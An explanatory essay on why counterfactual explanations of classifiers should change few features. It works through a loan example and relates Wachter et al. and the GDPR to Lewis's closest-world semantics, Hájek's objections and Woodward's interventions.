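# Why a counterfactual explanation of a classifier should change few variables: Lewis, Woodward, Aguilera-Ventura and the formal definitions

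## What a counterfactual explanation of a classifier says

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, based on a description of the case. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and everything else, and a bank's credit model sorts loan applicants into acceptances and rejections. The description is a list of features with their values, such as "income: 30,000 pounds" and "permanent job: no". Mathematically, the classifier is a function $f$ that assigns a class to every possible combination of feature values. This definition covers any such function, whether it is three lines of rules or a neural network with millions of parameters. The *instance* is the list of values the classifier received in the case to be explained.

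Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two questions that a person can ask about an unwelcome decision. In their example, Alice is not eligible for a loan. If she asks why, the answer is that her annual income is 20,000 dollars. If she asks why she did *not* get the loan, the answer is that she would have been eligible with an income of 35,000 dollars. This second answer is a counterfactual explanation. It tells Alice what would have had to be different by giving the class that the classifier would have assigned to an input it never received.

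A counterfactual explanation of a classifier is a statement of the form "if A had been true, C would have been true". Most statements of this kind are hard to check. Nobody can rerun the last twenty years to find out whether a town would have kept its school if the factory had stayed. Counterfactuals about a classifier are usually easy to check, because it has an output for every combination of features, and anyone who can query it can enter changed features and read off the result. But a great many of these counterfactuals are true, so anyone explaining the classifier's output has to choose among them.

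### The statement form and its legal purpose

The best-known form of counterfactual explanation for classifiers comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Such an explanation states that the classifier returned score $p$ because the variables $V$ had the values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ It then states that if $V$ had instead had the values $v_1', v_2', \ldots$, "and all other variables had remained constant", the score would have been $p'$. In the paper's example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that they would have been offered a loan if their income had been £45,000.

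The form allows $V$ to be any number of variables. A limit comes only in a further remark, that an ideal counterfactual "would alter values as little as possible" and so represent a closest possible world. The phrase "closest possible world" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held, roughly, that a counterfactual is true if its "then" clause holds in whichever situations satisfying its "if" clause are most like the actual one.

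Two separate demands are easily confused here. *Minimal departure* means that everything the "if" clause leaves out should stay as close to how it was as the "if" clause allows. *Minimal antecedent* means that the "if" clause itself should name as few changes as possible. Suppose the lender had told the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and a different address. This statement satisfies minimal departure, because nothing else has changed, but it violates minimal antecedent if the address made no difference.

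Wachter and colleagues adapted their form of explanation from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows that p only if S would not have believed p had p been false. Wachter and colleagues change the condition to say that S would not believe p if *q* were false. They then treat q as an explanation of the belief, and put the classifier in the place of S. The explanation need not be a good reason for the belief. In their example, someone finds a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn, and the birth date explains the trust whether or not it has any bearing on honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a classifier can be correct even if nobody knows how income, employment and repayment affect one another in the world, because it concerns only what the output depended on.

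The purpose was legal as much as technical. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Article 22(3) gives them a right to contest such decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation nonetheless contained no binding right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. They also doubted that laypeople would learn much from a description of how a complex model works, and they noted that companies have trade secrets to protect. Short if-then statements avoid both problems. Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies provide these statements for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, to help people understand a decision, give them grounds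 to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result next time.

The second aim shows why a short explanation is useful. Article 16 lets a person correct inaccurate data, but the company does not have to tell her which records influenced the decision, and she may have tens of thousands to check. If the explanation names only her income, she can check that one entry.

Selbst and Powles disputed that reading of the law in 2017, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, replying that the regulation's rights in combination already required explanation in practice. The courts have since moved in that direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives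 her "a genuine right to an explanation". It added that the Austrian court hearing her case "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that this "could in particular be appropriate". European law therefore permits counterfactual explanations and even points towards them, but the court did not require them or ask for the smallest variation or the one with the fewest variables.

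### A loan classifier with three features

In *Counterfactual Reasoning via Grounded Distance*, Aguilera-Ventura, Herzig and colleagues (2023) describe a loan classifier with three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a permanent job, whether she earns at least 3,000 euros a month, and whether she is an EU citizen. The classifier accepts anyone who has a permanent job, or who has both the salary and the citizenship, and rejects everybody else.

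The applicant in the example is an EU citizen with neither the job nor the salary, and the classifier rejects her. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible inputs. The last column of the table lists the features on which each input differs from hers.

| Permanent job | Salary of at least €3,000 | EU citizen | Decision | Differs from the applicant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reject | citizenship |
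| no | no | yes | reject | nothing (this is the applicant) |
| no | yes | no | reject | salary, citizenship |
| yes | no | no | accept | job, citizenship |
| no | yes | yes | accept | salary |
| yes | no | yes | accept | job |
| yes | yes | no | accept | job, salary, citizenship |
| yes | yes | yes | accept | job, salary |

That leaves seven other rows, and so seven candidate answers to the question of what would have had to be different.

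Changing only her citizenship would leave her rejected. Changing only her salary would get her accepted, since she already has the citizenship required with it. Changing only her job status would also get her accepted. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues show that her low salary "counterfactually explains" the rejection, meaning that the classifier rejected her and would not have done so if her salary had been at least 3,000 euros. Her lack of a permanent job also explains the rejection in this sense.

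In another row, she has both the job and the salary. "If you had had a permanent job and earned at least 3,000 euros a month, you would have got the loan" is true of this classifier, but either change alone would have been enough. If she takes the statement as advice, she may pursue both changes when she needs only one. Changing her job and citizenship together is even odder. She would be accepted, but because of the job alone, and a statement that mentions both could make her think that her EU citizenship had counted against her.

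In one row, changing salary and citizenship together leaves her rejected, although changing salary alone reverses the decision. Adding a change to the "if" clause of a true counterfactual can therefore make it false.

The same row shows why the clause about other variables matters. The salary answer doesn't mention citizenship, but it is true only because the applicant's citizenship stays the same. This matters to anyone using such explanations to look for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision was independent of race. Neither of the applicant's one-feature answers changes her citizenship, yet this classifier would reject a non-citizen with the higher salary and no permanent job, and would not reject a citizen in the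 same position.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use the same function, without the story, as the running example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. They write it as "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$", where $x_1$ corresponds to citizenship, $x_2$ to salary and $x_3$ to the job. They explain the same input and find the same two one-feature explanations.

### Fewest changes, and no superfluous changes

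To say exactly what is wrong with the job-and-salary answer, one needs a way to compare changes. The simplest is to count. The *Hamming distance* between two inputs, also written $L_0$, is the number of features on which they disagree:

$$d_H(v, x) = |\{\, i : v_i \neq x_i \,\}|$$

Here $v$ is the instance, $x$ is some other input, and $v_i$ and $x_i$ are their values for feature $i$. Three rows of the table lie at distance 1 from the applicant, three at distance 2 and one at distance 3. The measure also applies to features with more than two values, but it ignores how far a value moves. A rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as one change, and so does a rise from £30,000 to £30,001.

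A *count-minimal change* flips the decision by altering as few features as possible. Formally, a change from $v$ to $x$ is count-minimal if $f(x) \neq f(v)$ and no other input $y$ with $f(y) \neq f(v)$ is closer to $v$ in Hamming distance. For the applicant, changing either the job or the salary alone flips the decision, so a count-minimal change need not be unique.

The other definition compares a set of changed features only with its own subsets, so it doesn't need to count features. A *subset-minimal change* flips the decision, and no change to only some of the same features would flip it. Let $D(x)$ be the set of features on which $x$ differs from $v$. Moving to $x$ is subset-minimal if $f(x) \neq f(v)$ and no $y$ with $f(y) \neq f(v)$ has a $D(y)$ that is a proper subset of $D(x)$. Changing job and salary together fails this test because changing the job alone flips the decision, and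 changing job and citizenship fails for the same reason. The two one-feature changes pass because the only smaller change is no change at all.

The two definitions agree for this applicant, but not in general. Every count-minimal change is subset-minimal, because if only some of its features had been enough, a change with fewer features would have succeeded. However, a subset-minimal change need not be count-minimal, as the first row of the table shows. A second applicant has no permanent job, no adequate salary and no EU citizenship. Changing the job alone flips the decision, and this is the only count-minimal change. Changing both salary and citizenship also flips it, but changing either one alone does not. The change to salary and citizenship is therefore subset-minimal, although it alters two features where one would have been enough.

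The choice of definition can matter to the person asking. If the second applicant expects to become a citizen next spring and sees no prospect of a permanent post, the two-feature answer is the one she can use, but a lender who gives out only count-minimal changes will never mention it to her. Subset-minimality keeps that answer and still excludes those with unnecessary changes. It seems the better definition if the objection is that an explanation includes more than it needs to. An objection to length alone calls for counting the changes instead.

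### Why the short answers?

A preference for small changes is common in this literature. Amgoud and Cooper list minimality, making the smallest possible change to the original input, among the properties that researchers have proposed for choosing between counterfactuals. Methods differ in how they define "smallest". Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals should ideally carry a minimal amount of information, but they add that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, since it can fall on something that the person cannot alter or that is unlikely to happen. They recommend giving several different answers in many situations. They also allow an answer to change income and career together when that is more realistic, which is very close to the job-and-salary answer that looked wasteful above.

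According to the table, changing the applicant's job alone, her salary alone, or both would have got her the loan. Why prefer the explanations that change only one variable, and does any theory of counterfactuals require this preference?

Lewis's appeal to the closest possible world does not by itself favor explanations that change fewer variables. The row in which only the job changes is nearer to the applicant's own row than the one in which job and salary both change, but these are the closest situations for two different "if" clauses. For "if you had had the job and the salary", the closest situation is the one with both, and there the classifier accepts her. The longer conditional is therefore true, as are the shorter ones. Any reason to prefer the shorter ones has to come from somewhere else in Lewis, from a different theory such as James Woodward's, which ties explanation to what happens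 when someone sets a variable from outside, or from the needs of a person who must read the answer and decide what to do.

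## Setting up the comparison: Lewis's closest possible worlds

The term "closest possible world" comes from a theory of what makes counterfactual conditionals true. Robert Stalnaker published one version in 1968, and David Lewis published a more permissive one in 1973. Neither was writing about classifiers, so applying the theory to a rejected loan application requires first deciding what counts as a world and what makes a world close.

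### One closest world or several

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the "if" clause to their beliefs for the sake of argument, adjust the other beliefs until everything is consistent again, and check whether the "then" clause is now true. To get from belief to truth, Stalnaker replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things might have been. A selection function $s$ takes an "if" clause $A$ and a world $w$, and returns a single world in which $A$ is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from $w$. Writing $A > C$ for "if A had been true, C would have been true", the rule is:

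$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \iff C \text{ is true at } s(A, w)$$

Minimal departure means that the selected world may differ from $w$ only where the "if" clause explicitly or implicitly requires it. If $A$ is already true at $w$, the function must return $w$ itself, because no other world is as similar to $w$ as $w$ is. Philosophers call this condition *centering*. Under centering, a conditional with a true "if" clause is true exactly when its "then" clause is.

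In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, which reprints his 1973 essay, Lewis accepts most of this but denies that there is always exactly one closest world. His example goes back to the logician W. V. Quine. Suppose that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Making both French seems to depart no further from the facts than making both Italian, so two worlds tie as closest. Lewis therefore requires $C$ to be true in every closest world. "If they had been compatriots, they would have been French" is then false, and so is the same sentence with "Italian", but "they would have been French or Italian" is true. It is also true that they *might* have been French, since they are French in one of the closest worlds. Stalnaker later preferred to keep a single selected world and choose arbitrarily between tied worlds. A conditional is then true if it holds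 whichever tied world is selected, and indeterminate if it holds for some selections but not others.

There may also be no closest world, as with "if I were over 7 feet tall". In any world where Lewis is over 7 feet tall, he exceeds 7 feet by some amount, and a world where he exceeds it by half as much seems closer to the actual world, so there is always a closer one. The *limit assumption* is that there is always at least one closest world. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, avoids this assumption. He counts the conditional as true if some world where $A$ and $C$ are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where $A$ is true and $C$ is false, or if no world makes $A$ true. Where closest worlds exist, this is equivalent to checking that $C$ is true in all of them.

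Lewis leaves "close" vague on purpose. How similar two worlds are overall depends on many similarities and differences, and how much each one counts varies with context. For example, Lewis thinks it can be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, but not both in the same context.

### Nixon and the button

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine found a case where Lewis's vague standard of closeness seemed to give the wrong answer. Take the conditional "If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war." It is true, or at least it is easy to imagine that it is. But a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world that has had a nuclear war. The world without the war ought therefore to be closer, and Lewis's rule then makes the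 conditional false.

Lewis replied that Fine should have started from conditionals whose truth is clear and looked for the similarity relation that makes them true, instead of first deciding which worlds look alike and using that to test the theory. He imagined a world $w_0$ with deterministic laws, where the button works perfectly and nobody presses it, and compared it with four kinds of world in which Nixon presses it.

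| World | What happens | Violations of $w_0$'s laws | Match with $w_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and war follows | one small one | exact until just before, then very poor |
| $w_2$ | Nixon presses the button and events obey every law | none | never exact, even in the distant past |
| $w_3$ | As in $w_1$, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | two small ones | exact until just before, then approximate |
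| $w_4$ | As in $w_3$, but every trace vanishes too, including the fingerprint and Nixon's memory | one small one and one huge one | exact before, and exact again soon after |

Fine's conditional is true only if $w_1$ is the closest. For it to beat $w_2$, a long stretch of exact match must be worth a small "miracle", Lewis's word for a violation of the actual laws. For it to beat $w_3$, a merely approximate match must not be worth even a small miracle. And since $w_4$ must lose as well, no amount of exact match can be worth a huge one. This gives a ranking of what matters, most important first:

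1. avoiding large, widespread violations of law;
2. making the region of exact match in particular facts as large as possible;
3. avoiding small, local violations of law;
4. approximate match in particular facts, which has little weight or none.

Lewis was unsure whether the last item should count a little or not at all, because published examples supported both answers. He also admitted that the ranking does not match how people judge similarity when asked directly. A distance between two inputs to a classifier can therefore seem like a natural measure of similarity and still give the wrong conditionals.

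### From worlds to input vectors

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) explicitly translate Lewis's terms to classifiers in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*. The possible worlds are the input vectors, which are all the combinations of feature values the classifier could receive. The actual world is the instance being explained. A mathematical distance between inputs determines which worlds are closer. A statement about a feature is true at an input if the input has that feature, and a statement about the decision is true at an input if the classifier returns that decision for it.

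The classifier therefore plays the role of the laws. It is the same function at every world, and no world violates it. No law connects one feature with another either, so changing a salary while keeping the job the same requires no miracle. Two of the four items in Lewis's ranking concern violations of law, so they cannot distinguish between these worlds. The other two are exact match and approximate match, and approximate match counts for little. This seems to favor counting the features that match exactly, but Lewis's ranking concerns regions of space and time and does not automatically apply to a list of features.

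The translation loses some realism. Asher and colleagues say that their simplest distance assumes the features are independent of one another and cover everything causally relevant, and that both assumptions are false for typical learning algorithms. Permanent jobs and good salaries, for example, tend to go together. Woodward's interventions, a rival to Lewis's small miracles, offer another justification for changing one of these features without the other.

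But something is gained as well. Lewis wrote that we dream of a world where the "if" clause holds and everything else is exactly as it was, and he thought the dream hopeless. Suppose Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon. Were his ambitions the same? Had his men prepared the boats? "Differences never come singly," Lewis concluded. Among input vectors they do. Let $S$ be the features that the "if" clause mentions and $a$ the values it gives them. Take the instance $v$, overwrite the features in $S$ with $a$, and call the result $v[S := a]$. Any other input that satisfies the clause has the same values on $S$ and also differs from $v$ somewhere outside $S$. It is therefore further away, both in Hamming distance and by any other measure that grows whenever one more feature changes. So there is exactly one closest world. Ties cannot occur, Stalnaker and Lewis agree, and the truth condition for a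 decision $c$ shrinks to a single query:

$$f(v[S := a]) = c$$

For "if" clauses of this kind, it doesn't matter which of these distances one uses. The formula also shows why adding a condition to the "if" clause can make a true conditional false, as happened when the salary answer also took away the applicant's citizenship. Stalnaker's example is a match that would light if someone struck it, but not if it had also spent the night in water.

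Wachter and colleagues go further and specify in the statement itself that the other variables stay the same. The "if" clause then describes one input completely, so closeness is not needed to pick it out.

### True conditionals with idle changes

The answer "if she had had the job and the salary, she would have got the loan" looked wasteful for the loan applicant, but it is true on this account.

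Lewis's theory excludes only those departures from the actual world that the "if" clause does not require. The change in salary may seem unnecessary, but the theory does not exclude it, because this clause requires it. Lewis's rule minimizes departure from the actual world among worlds where a given clause is true. It does not compare that clause with a shorter one, so it does not identify the minimal antecedent.

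Stalnaker considered the view that a conditional asserts a connection between its two parts, and rejected it. In his example, from the time of the Vietnam War, someone thinks the United States will certainly use nuclear weapons, whatever China does. This person believes that "if the Chinese enter the conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons" is true, and also that China's entry would make no difference. Gundersen and Kallestrup discuss the general pattern, in which the same outcome would follow whether the if-clause was true or false. The loan applicant's citizenship fits this pattern, because the classifier rejects the applicant with or without it.

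Asher and colleagues define the two demands separately. Suppose a change gives new values to a set of features $i$ and flips the decision. For minimal departure, they call the change "minimally appropriate" if no input with the same new values on $i$ and the same new decision is nearer to the instance. For the subset version of the minimal antecedent, they call it "sufficiently appropriate" if no change to only some of the features in $i$ would flip the decision. In the version of their theorem connecting logic with distance for yes-or-no features, a conditional is true exactly when there is a minimally appropriate change on the features it names, whether or not that change is also sufficiently appropriate.

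They also remark that with yes-or-no features a change trivially meets both demands. This is true of minimal departure, since the features outside $i$ keep their values, but not of the two demands together. The job-and-salary change is a counterexample because it is minimally appropriate, yet changing the job alone would have been enough.

### What would have had to be different?

Software that produces counterfactual explanations usually searches the inputs that get a different decision for the one nearest to the instance, rather than starting with an "if" clause about features. Asher and colleagues observe that, with the right distance measure, this smallest change gives the closest possible world in which the classification differs. They are correct, but the "if" clause has changed to "if the decision had been different".

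Lewis's rule does select the fewest changes that alter the decision, provided that the "if" clause is about the decision and the distance counts features, as Hamming distance does. The two accepted inputs closest to the applicant are then one that changes only her job and one that changes only her salary. They tie, just as changing Bizet's nationality ties with changing Verdi's. It is therefore true that if the decision had been different, exactly one feature would have been different, but false that it would have been the job.

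But this conditional runs backwards, from the decision to the data that produced it. Lewis discusses such *backtracking counterfactuals* with a story about two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks that both lines of reasoning can be acceptable, but that the first is standard. On the standard reading, the past stays as it was and Jim asks despite his pride.

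On the standard reading, if the bank's decision had been different, the applicant's file would have been exactly the same, and a tiny miracle in the bank's computer would have turned "reject" into "accept". Nobody wants that explanation, because it identifies nothing that would have been different about her. The translation avoids it only because it contains no world in which the classifier misfires. In all its worlds, as in $w_2$ in the Nixon case, the laws hold perfectly, so a different decision requires different earlier facts. The 1979 ranking places such worlds below $w_1$. Lewis objected to $w_2$ partly because its differences would run back through the whole of history. With a classifier, the differences stop at the input, so backtracking is much less of a problem.

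The search is still legitimate. Lewis allows that some conversations call for a backtracking reading, and he notes that English tends to mark it with phrases such as "would have to have been". An applicant who asks what would have had to be different is asking for that reading. But she can't use the ranking from the Nixon case to answer her question, because Lewis designed it to make backtracking arguments fail.

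von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe the choice as a dilemma. In a deterministic system, a different outcome needs either a break in the laws or different starting conditions, and backtracking takes the second option. In their example, $Y$ is the sum of $X$ and a background quantity $U_Y$. Both are 1, so $Y$ is 2. What if $Y$ had been 3? With the equation intact, $X$ could have been 2, or $U_Y$ could have been 2, or each could have been 1.5, and there are infinitely many other solutions. Only a measure of closeness can choose among them, and closeness need not favour few changes. Ordinary straight-line distance prefers 1.5 and 1.5, which alters both quantities, whereas counting prefers to alter one.

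### The missing premise

A backtracking search can thus produce a short "if" clause, provided we have already decided to count changed variables. But the applicant finally receives a forward conditional about features, and Lewis's theory gives no reason to prefer short forward conditionals. Preferring them requires a further premise about what makes a good explanation.

One natural requirement is that an explanation should mention only what makes a difference. Lewis built his theory of causation on a similar notion, counterfactual dependence. Roughly, $C$ depends on $A$ if $C$ would have been true had $A$ been true, and false had $A$ been false. But the wasteful answer passes this test. With both the job and the salary, the applicant would have got the loan. If she had not had both, she would not have got it. Centering makes this second conditional true automatically, since she in fact lacks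 both and the classifier rejected her. The test therefore has to apply to the parts of the "if" clause as well as to the whole.

Testing the cited changes one at a time is still not enough. Suppose a classifier uses three yes-or-no features and accepts an applicant when an odd number of them are "yes". An applicant with three "no" features is rejected, and changing all three gets her accepted. If any one change is left out, she has two "yes" features and is rejected. Each change therefore makes a difference given the other two, but any one of them alone would have been enough. To exclude the three-feature answer, the premise must require subset-minimality, meaning that no smaller selection from the cited changes would have been enough.

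The other candidate is economy, the rule of giving the shortest true answer. This leads to count-minimal changes, and it has to be justified by the reader's limited time and attention, since longer answers are just as true. Asher and colleagues also start from the reader, but they hold that an explanation should correct whatever false or incomplete belief made the decision surprising, and should reveal any prejudicial factor that affected it. An applicant denied a loan partly because she is a woman needs to learn this even if a conditional about her income is equally short and equally true. An explanation that meets their requirements can therefore need several conditionals when one would be enough under the economy rule.

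### Hájek's case against "most similar worlds"

All this assumes that Lewis and Stalnaker were roughly right about counterfactuals, as most philosophers believe. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), argues that they were not. He thinks the "most" in "most similar worlds" is as much a problem as the "similar", because any theory that evaluates counterfactuals only at the most similar worlds leaves out possibilities that should count. Some of his objections no longer apply when the worlds are a finite set of input vectors, but others become more serious.

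Hájek first uses the example of the tall man against Lewis. If worlds get closer as the extra height shrinks, then for every number $n$ it is true that if Lewis were over 7 feet tall, he would exceed 7 feet by less than $1/n$ of an inch. Together, these conditionals imply that he would exceed 7 feet by less than every positive amount, which is impossible. Hájek concludes that Lewis should have accepted the limit assumption. The assumption holds for classifiers because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out, it always holds when there are finitely many worlds.

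Accepting it still leaves a related problem, which Hájek calls implausible specificity. It is then true that if Lewis were at least 7 feet tall, he would be exactly 7 feet tall. Similarly, if your income is £30,000 and distance depends on the size of the change, the nearest higher income is £30,001. So "if your income had been higher, you would still not have got the loan" is true, even though an income of £45,000 would have got you the loan. Putting a definite value in the "if" clause avoids the problem.

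One of Hájek's objections concerns Lewis's 1979 ranking, which favours worlds that match actual history exactly for as long as possible. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year. The ranking implies that if he had, he would have waited until the last moment, midnight on New Year's Eve, and so would everyone else who had not clicked all year. This objection does not affect classifiers, since an input vector has no history to match.

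He also objects that similarity conflicts with chance. Nobody tossed the fair coin in his pocket, and it is not true that it would have landed heads if someone had. A defender of Lewis can answer that the heads-worlds and the tails-worlds are equally close. Hájek replies that the closest worlds would then have to include every outcome with a real chance, which would go a long way towards replacing similarity with chance. Lewis later added that freakish coincidences make a world less similar to ours, but Hájek thinks this depends too much on what people find remarkable. A deterministic classifier involves no chance between the input and the decision, but the conflict returns in the backward search. Hájek imagines a traveller who arrives a minute early. In the most similar world where she gets lost, she does so very briefly and arrives on time, even if most ways of getting lost on that route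 would have made her late. Similarly, the nearest accepted input may describe a very rare kind of applicant.

The objection from "or" applies fully to classifiers. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, because Baghdad is not in Italy. But if Rome is the closer possibility, a similarity theory makes the sentence true. The same happens with the loan classifier in "If the applicant had had a permanent job, or had had the salary but not the citizenship, she would have got the loan." The nearest input that satisfies the "if" clause has just the job, so the conditional is true, although the classifier rejects the other combination. Defenders reply that "or" does not always cover both options. Their example is that if Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies in the Second World War, it would have joined the Axis, which does not imply that it would have joined the Axis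 if it had joined the Allies. Others attribute the apparent falsity of the Rome sentence to conversational habits, not to its meaning. Hájek answers that he needs only that one sentence to be false, whatever the reason. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, reports a further problem found by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion: "not both A and B" behaves differently in an "if" clause from "not A or not B", although the two are true in exactly the same worlds. People who write explanations for applicants can avoid the dispute by giving each alternative its own sentence.

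The clause "if the decision had been different" is extremely unspecific. The loan classifier accepts five possible inputs, but under Lewis's rule with Hamming distance only the closest two count. The rule therefore implies that exactly one feature would have been different, as though the applicant could not have got the loan with both a job and a salary. Hájek would reject this, and it is hard to see what fact about the applicant could make it true. A defender might reply that context determines what counts as close, or that a theory of meaning need only give the form of the ordering and leave its content open. Hájek objects to the second reply that a theory with an unspecified ordering makes no predictions about particular conditionals.

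A better defence for classifiers is to give up the claim that the nearest input is where the applicant would have been. The search then only picks which forward conditional to tell her, and that conditional can be true on anyone's theory. Hájek proposes that a counterfactual is true only if the chance of the "then" clause, given the "if" clause, was 1 shortly before the time in question. This strict standard makes "if the cup had been released, it would have fallen" false, because there was a tiny chance of an updraft, and Hájek accepts that most everyday counterfactuals are at best approximately true. Yet a conditional that specifies an entire input to a deterministic classifier meets even this standard. But if distance only helps to choose among true statements, Lewis's account of truth no longer supports the preference for a small distance, and anyone who wants few variables has to argue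 for them directly.

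## Deciding which variables may be changed separately: Woodward's interventions

One feature of an input vector can change while the rest stay the same, because no law connects the features. In real life, though, people who earn more usually save more, so an applicant who gets a raise will probably not keep the same bank balance for long. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gives an account of causation in which he explains what it means to change one variable separately from the others, and why doing so helps us explain things.

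### Setting a variable from outside

Causes and effects, for Woodward, are variables: properties that can take more than one value. An intervention on a variable $X$ with respect to $Y$ changes $X$ in such a way that if $Y$ changes too, it does so only because $X$ did. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, list his conditions. Imagine a switch $I$ that someone turns on:

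1. $I$ causes $X$, and the value of $X$ now depends on $I$ alone.
2. $X$ therefore no longer depends on whatever used to determine it.
3. Any effect that $I$ has on $Y$ runs through $X$.
4. The other causes of $Y$, meaning those that are not on a path from $X$ to $Y$, go on affecting it just as before.

Turning a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading with respect to a storm, and it does not affect the weather. Lowering the air pressure also moves the needle, but it violates the third condition, because air pressure affects the weather without going through the needle.

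A generalisation $Y = G(X)$ is *invariant* if it holds under at least one intervention that changes $X$ from $x_0$ to some $x_1$ for which $G(x_1) \neq G(x_0)$. Woodward counts a generalisation as causal exactly when it is invariant in this sense, even if it is not a law of nature and holds only over a limited range. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, by contrast, had earlier held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and initial conditions. A well-known counterexample to their view is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. "Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy" is true, and it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this. Woodward's test correctly rules out the pills as an explanation, because the man would still not become pregnant if an intervention took them away.

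An explanation of why $Y$ has the value $y$ then consists of a generalisation $G$ and the statement that $X$ has the value $x$. Both must be at least approximately true. $G$ must imply that $Y$ takes the value $y$ under an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. There must also be an intervention that would change $X$ to another value $x'$, for which $G$ correctly gives a different value $y'$ of $Y$. Woodward counts this as an explanation because it lets someone work out what would have happened if things had been different.

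This account does not by itself favour short "if" clauses, because the definition allows $X$ to be a whole list of variables. In the loan example, $X$ can be the pair of job and salary. The classifier's rule is true, it gives a rejection for the applicant's actual pair of values, and it gives an acceptance when both are set to "yes". The wasteful job-and-salary answer therefore counts as explanatory. Woodward's contribution to the case for changing few variables must come from how he separates one cause from another.

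### Miracles and interventions

Lewis's small miracles play a similar role to Woodward's interventions, and Glynn compares the two in *Of Miracles and Interventions*. Lewis holds the past fixed until just before the miracle, while Woodward holds fixed every causal route to the effect that does not run through the cause. An intervention need not be a human action. In a deterministic world it would be a miracle, because the actual laws and starting conditions ruled it out, but not every miracle is an intervention.

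The difference matters when many things have a common cause. Suppose that an applicant moved to a new city, and that the move gave her a new postcode, a new bank branch, dozens of other new entries in her file, and a higher salary. None of those entries affects her salary, so it should have been the same even if they had all been different. But changing each entry separately takes dozens of small miracles, which together amount to a big one. Lewis's 1979 ranking puts avoiding big miracles first, so it counts as closer the world in which one small miracle stops her from moving at all. Her salary is lower in that world, so the entries are wrongly classed as causes of her salary. Woodward avoids this result because his third condition rules out stopping the move, which would affect her salary directly. He has to break the link between the move and each entry separately, however many miracles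 that takes.

Woodward also gives an example in which a miracle could have side effects. A driver in the left lane sees her exit on the right too late to take it, and so misses an appointment. The question is whether she would have been on time had she been in the right lane. If a miracle moves her car across at the last moment, other drivers may swerve or brake and block the exit. An earlier miracle may interfere with something else that affects when she arrives. An intervention in Woodward's sense includes any further miracles needed to prevent these side effects.

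Lewis hoped to define causation through counterfactuals, and counterfactuals through similarity, without using the word "cause". Woodward achieves his precision by using it in nearly every line of his definition of an intervention, and he accepts that his account therefore does not reduce causation to something else. Glynn thinks Woodward's verdicts can be had without giving up that reduction. He proposes to stipulate that the relevant worlds are those that match ours until the time of the candidate cause, where the smallest sufficient miracle then removes it, and where further small miracles keep certain actual events in place afterwards. In the driving case these events include the absence of a collision. The candidate counts as a cause if, for some choice of events to keep in place, the effect does not happen. This gives Woodward's verdicts without using any causal notion, but it gives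 up Lewis's aim of deriving the relevant worlds from a general theory of similarity.

The dispute about reduction matters little for a classifier. The circularity would matter to someone who did not yet know which variables affect which, but an engineer who has the program already knows that the features determine the decision and not the reverse.

### Two layers and nothing in between

In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) argue that existing classifier explanations rest on invariance under intervention, although researchers usually speak of "perturbing" a feature. In their example, the applicant Alice is a woman who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or own property, so it rejects her.

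Her sex and her lack of property together guarantee the rejection, whatever her job status and address. A minimal set of features that guarantees the decision in this way, regardless of the features it omits, is an *abductive explanation*. A *contrastive explanation* names features that can change the decision while the others stay fixed. Her sex alone is a contrastive explanation, because changing only her sex reverses the decision.

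Liu and Lorini note that this use of invariance differs slightly from Woodward's. In work with Christopher Hitchcock, Woodward applied the idea to the generalisation, which must continue to hold when the variables it relates change. In a classifier, the generalisation is the function $f$ itself, which holds for every input because nobody is altering the program. Therefore, only the invariance of the decision distinguishes one feature from another.

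They also observe that a classifier, seen from outside, is a very simple causal system, with input variables, one output variable and no intermediate variables. Long-standing disputes about correlation and causation, or about whether an explanation must describe a chain of events, arise only in more complicated systems.

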